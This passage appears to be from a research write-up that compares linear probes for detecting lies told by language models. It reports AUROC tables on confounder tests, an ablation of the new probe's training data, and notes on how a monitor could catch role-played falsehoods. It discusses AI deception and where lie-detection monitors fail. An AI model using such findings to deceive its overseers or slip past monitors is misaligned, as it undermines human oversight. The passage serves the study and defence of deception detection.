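| Role-play with a motive to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| "Did you lie?" after the answer | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat, about 130,000 paired answers | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
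| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Cooney and colleagues' follow-up probe, which reads the answer to "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328 when true and false answers shared a prompt. Giving the model an answer it didn't write is probably not the only reason for the drop, because the same probe scored 0.991 when both answers followed the assistant's prompt instead, where the false ones were out of place.

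Eight of the nine probes scored below chance on the compliance test. The ninth, based on "Are you being deceptive?", scored below chance on the original answers instead. The tests' repetitive wording probably contributed to some of the extreme values, such as the 0.000 and 1.000 for persona belief. With 200 near-identical arithmetic statements, a small shift in one direction can put almost every pair in the right or wrong order.

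### Is the new probe better or better trained?

von Klinski and colleagues' own probe learned from facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols. A third of its training data were questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, such as "No matter the question, always answer with No" before a question whose answer is yes. The correct answer still counted as true. In these examples, truth is the less likely answer and the one that breaks the instruction, so the training data directly target two of the three confounders in the tests. The perfect scores for likelihood and compliance show that the training worked, as the researchers say themselves, but they aren't a fair contest with probes that never saw such examples.

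An ablation, which adds the changes one at a time, shows where the gain came from:

| Version | Shared prompt | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain facts, last token of the statement | 0.607 | 0.070 |
| Same data, end-of-turn token | 0.898 | 0.164 |
| Chat format added | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Wrong-answer instructions added, same topics | 0.975 | 1.000 |
| Chemical symbols added | 0.976 | 1.000 |

On the shared-prompt test, nearly four fifths of the improvement over the plain-facts probe came from reading a different token, a tuning choice that was also available for that probe. The wrong-answer instructions added 0.090 and account for almost all of the improvement on the compliance test.

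The result for persona belief is stronger evidence, because the new training data contain no characters with beliefs of their own. On Gemma 3 27B, the chat-format probe scored 0.000 on this test and the new probe scored 0.999. Training a probe to ignore some confounders can apparently help it ignore another that was absent from its training data.

The new probe's gain is much smaller against the best older probe, which was trained on DolusChat. That dataset also avoids the system-prompt problem, since its true and false answers follow the same prompt. On the shared-prompt test, the new probe scored 0.075 higher than the DolusChat probe on Llama 3.3 70B and 0.033 higher on Gemma 4 31B, but 0.034 lower on Gemma 3 27B. The average gain is 0.025, and three models are too few to show that it would hold on others. However, the new probe needs far less training data and was the only probe to score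 at least 0.900 on all three models with both kinds of prompt.

A fair test of the probe designs would add the wrong-answer instructions to each older training set and retrain every probe. The follow-up question or the DolusChat data might work even better with those instructions. Another useful test would leave one confounder out of the training data at a time, as Ying and colleagues' results suggest doing with kinds of lie.

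A probe can pass tests for known confounders and still fail a new test. On Gemma 4, the follow-up probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confounder tests but only 0.171 with a shared prompt. Some other property must have caused the errors. One candidate is wording, as in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's work on supplied answers, because the false answers are in a character's voice and the true ones are in an assistant's.

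The comparison also lacks a prompted baseline, which would be very strong here. The researchers kept only questions that the models answered correctly as ordinary assistants. A monitor should therefore be able to detect nearly every falsehood by asking the same model each question again without the character's prompt and comparing the two answers. This takes an extra query and works only if the monitor can separate the question from the role-play, but where it can, a probe with an AUROC of 0.976 would add little.
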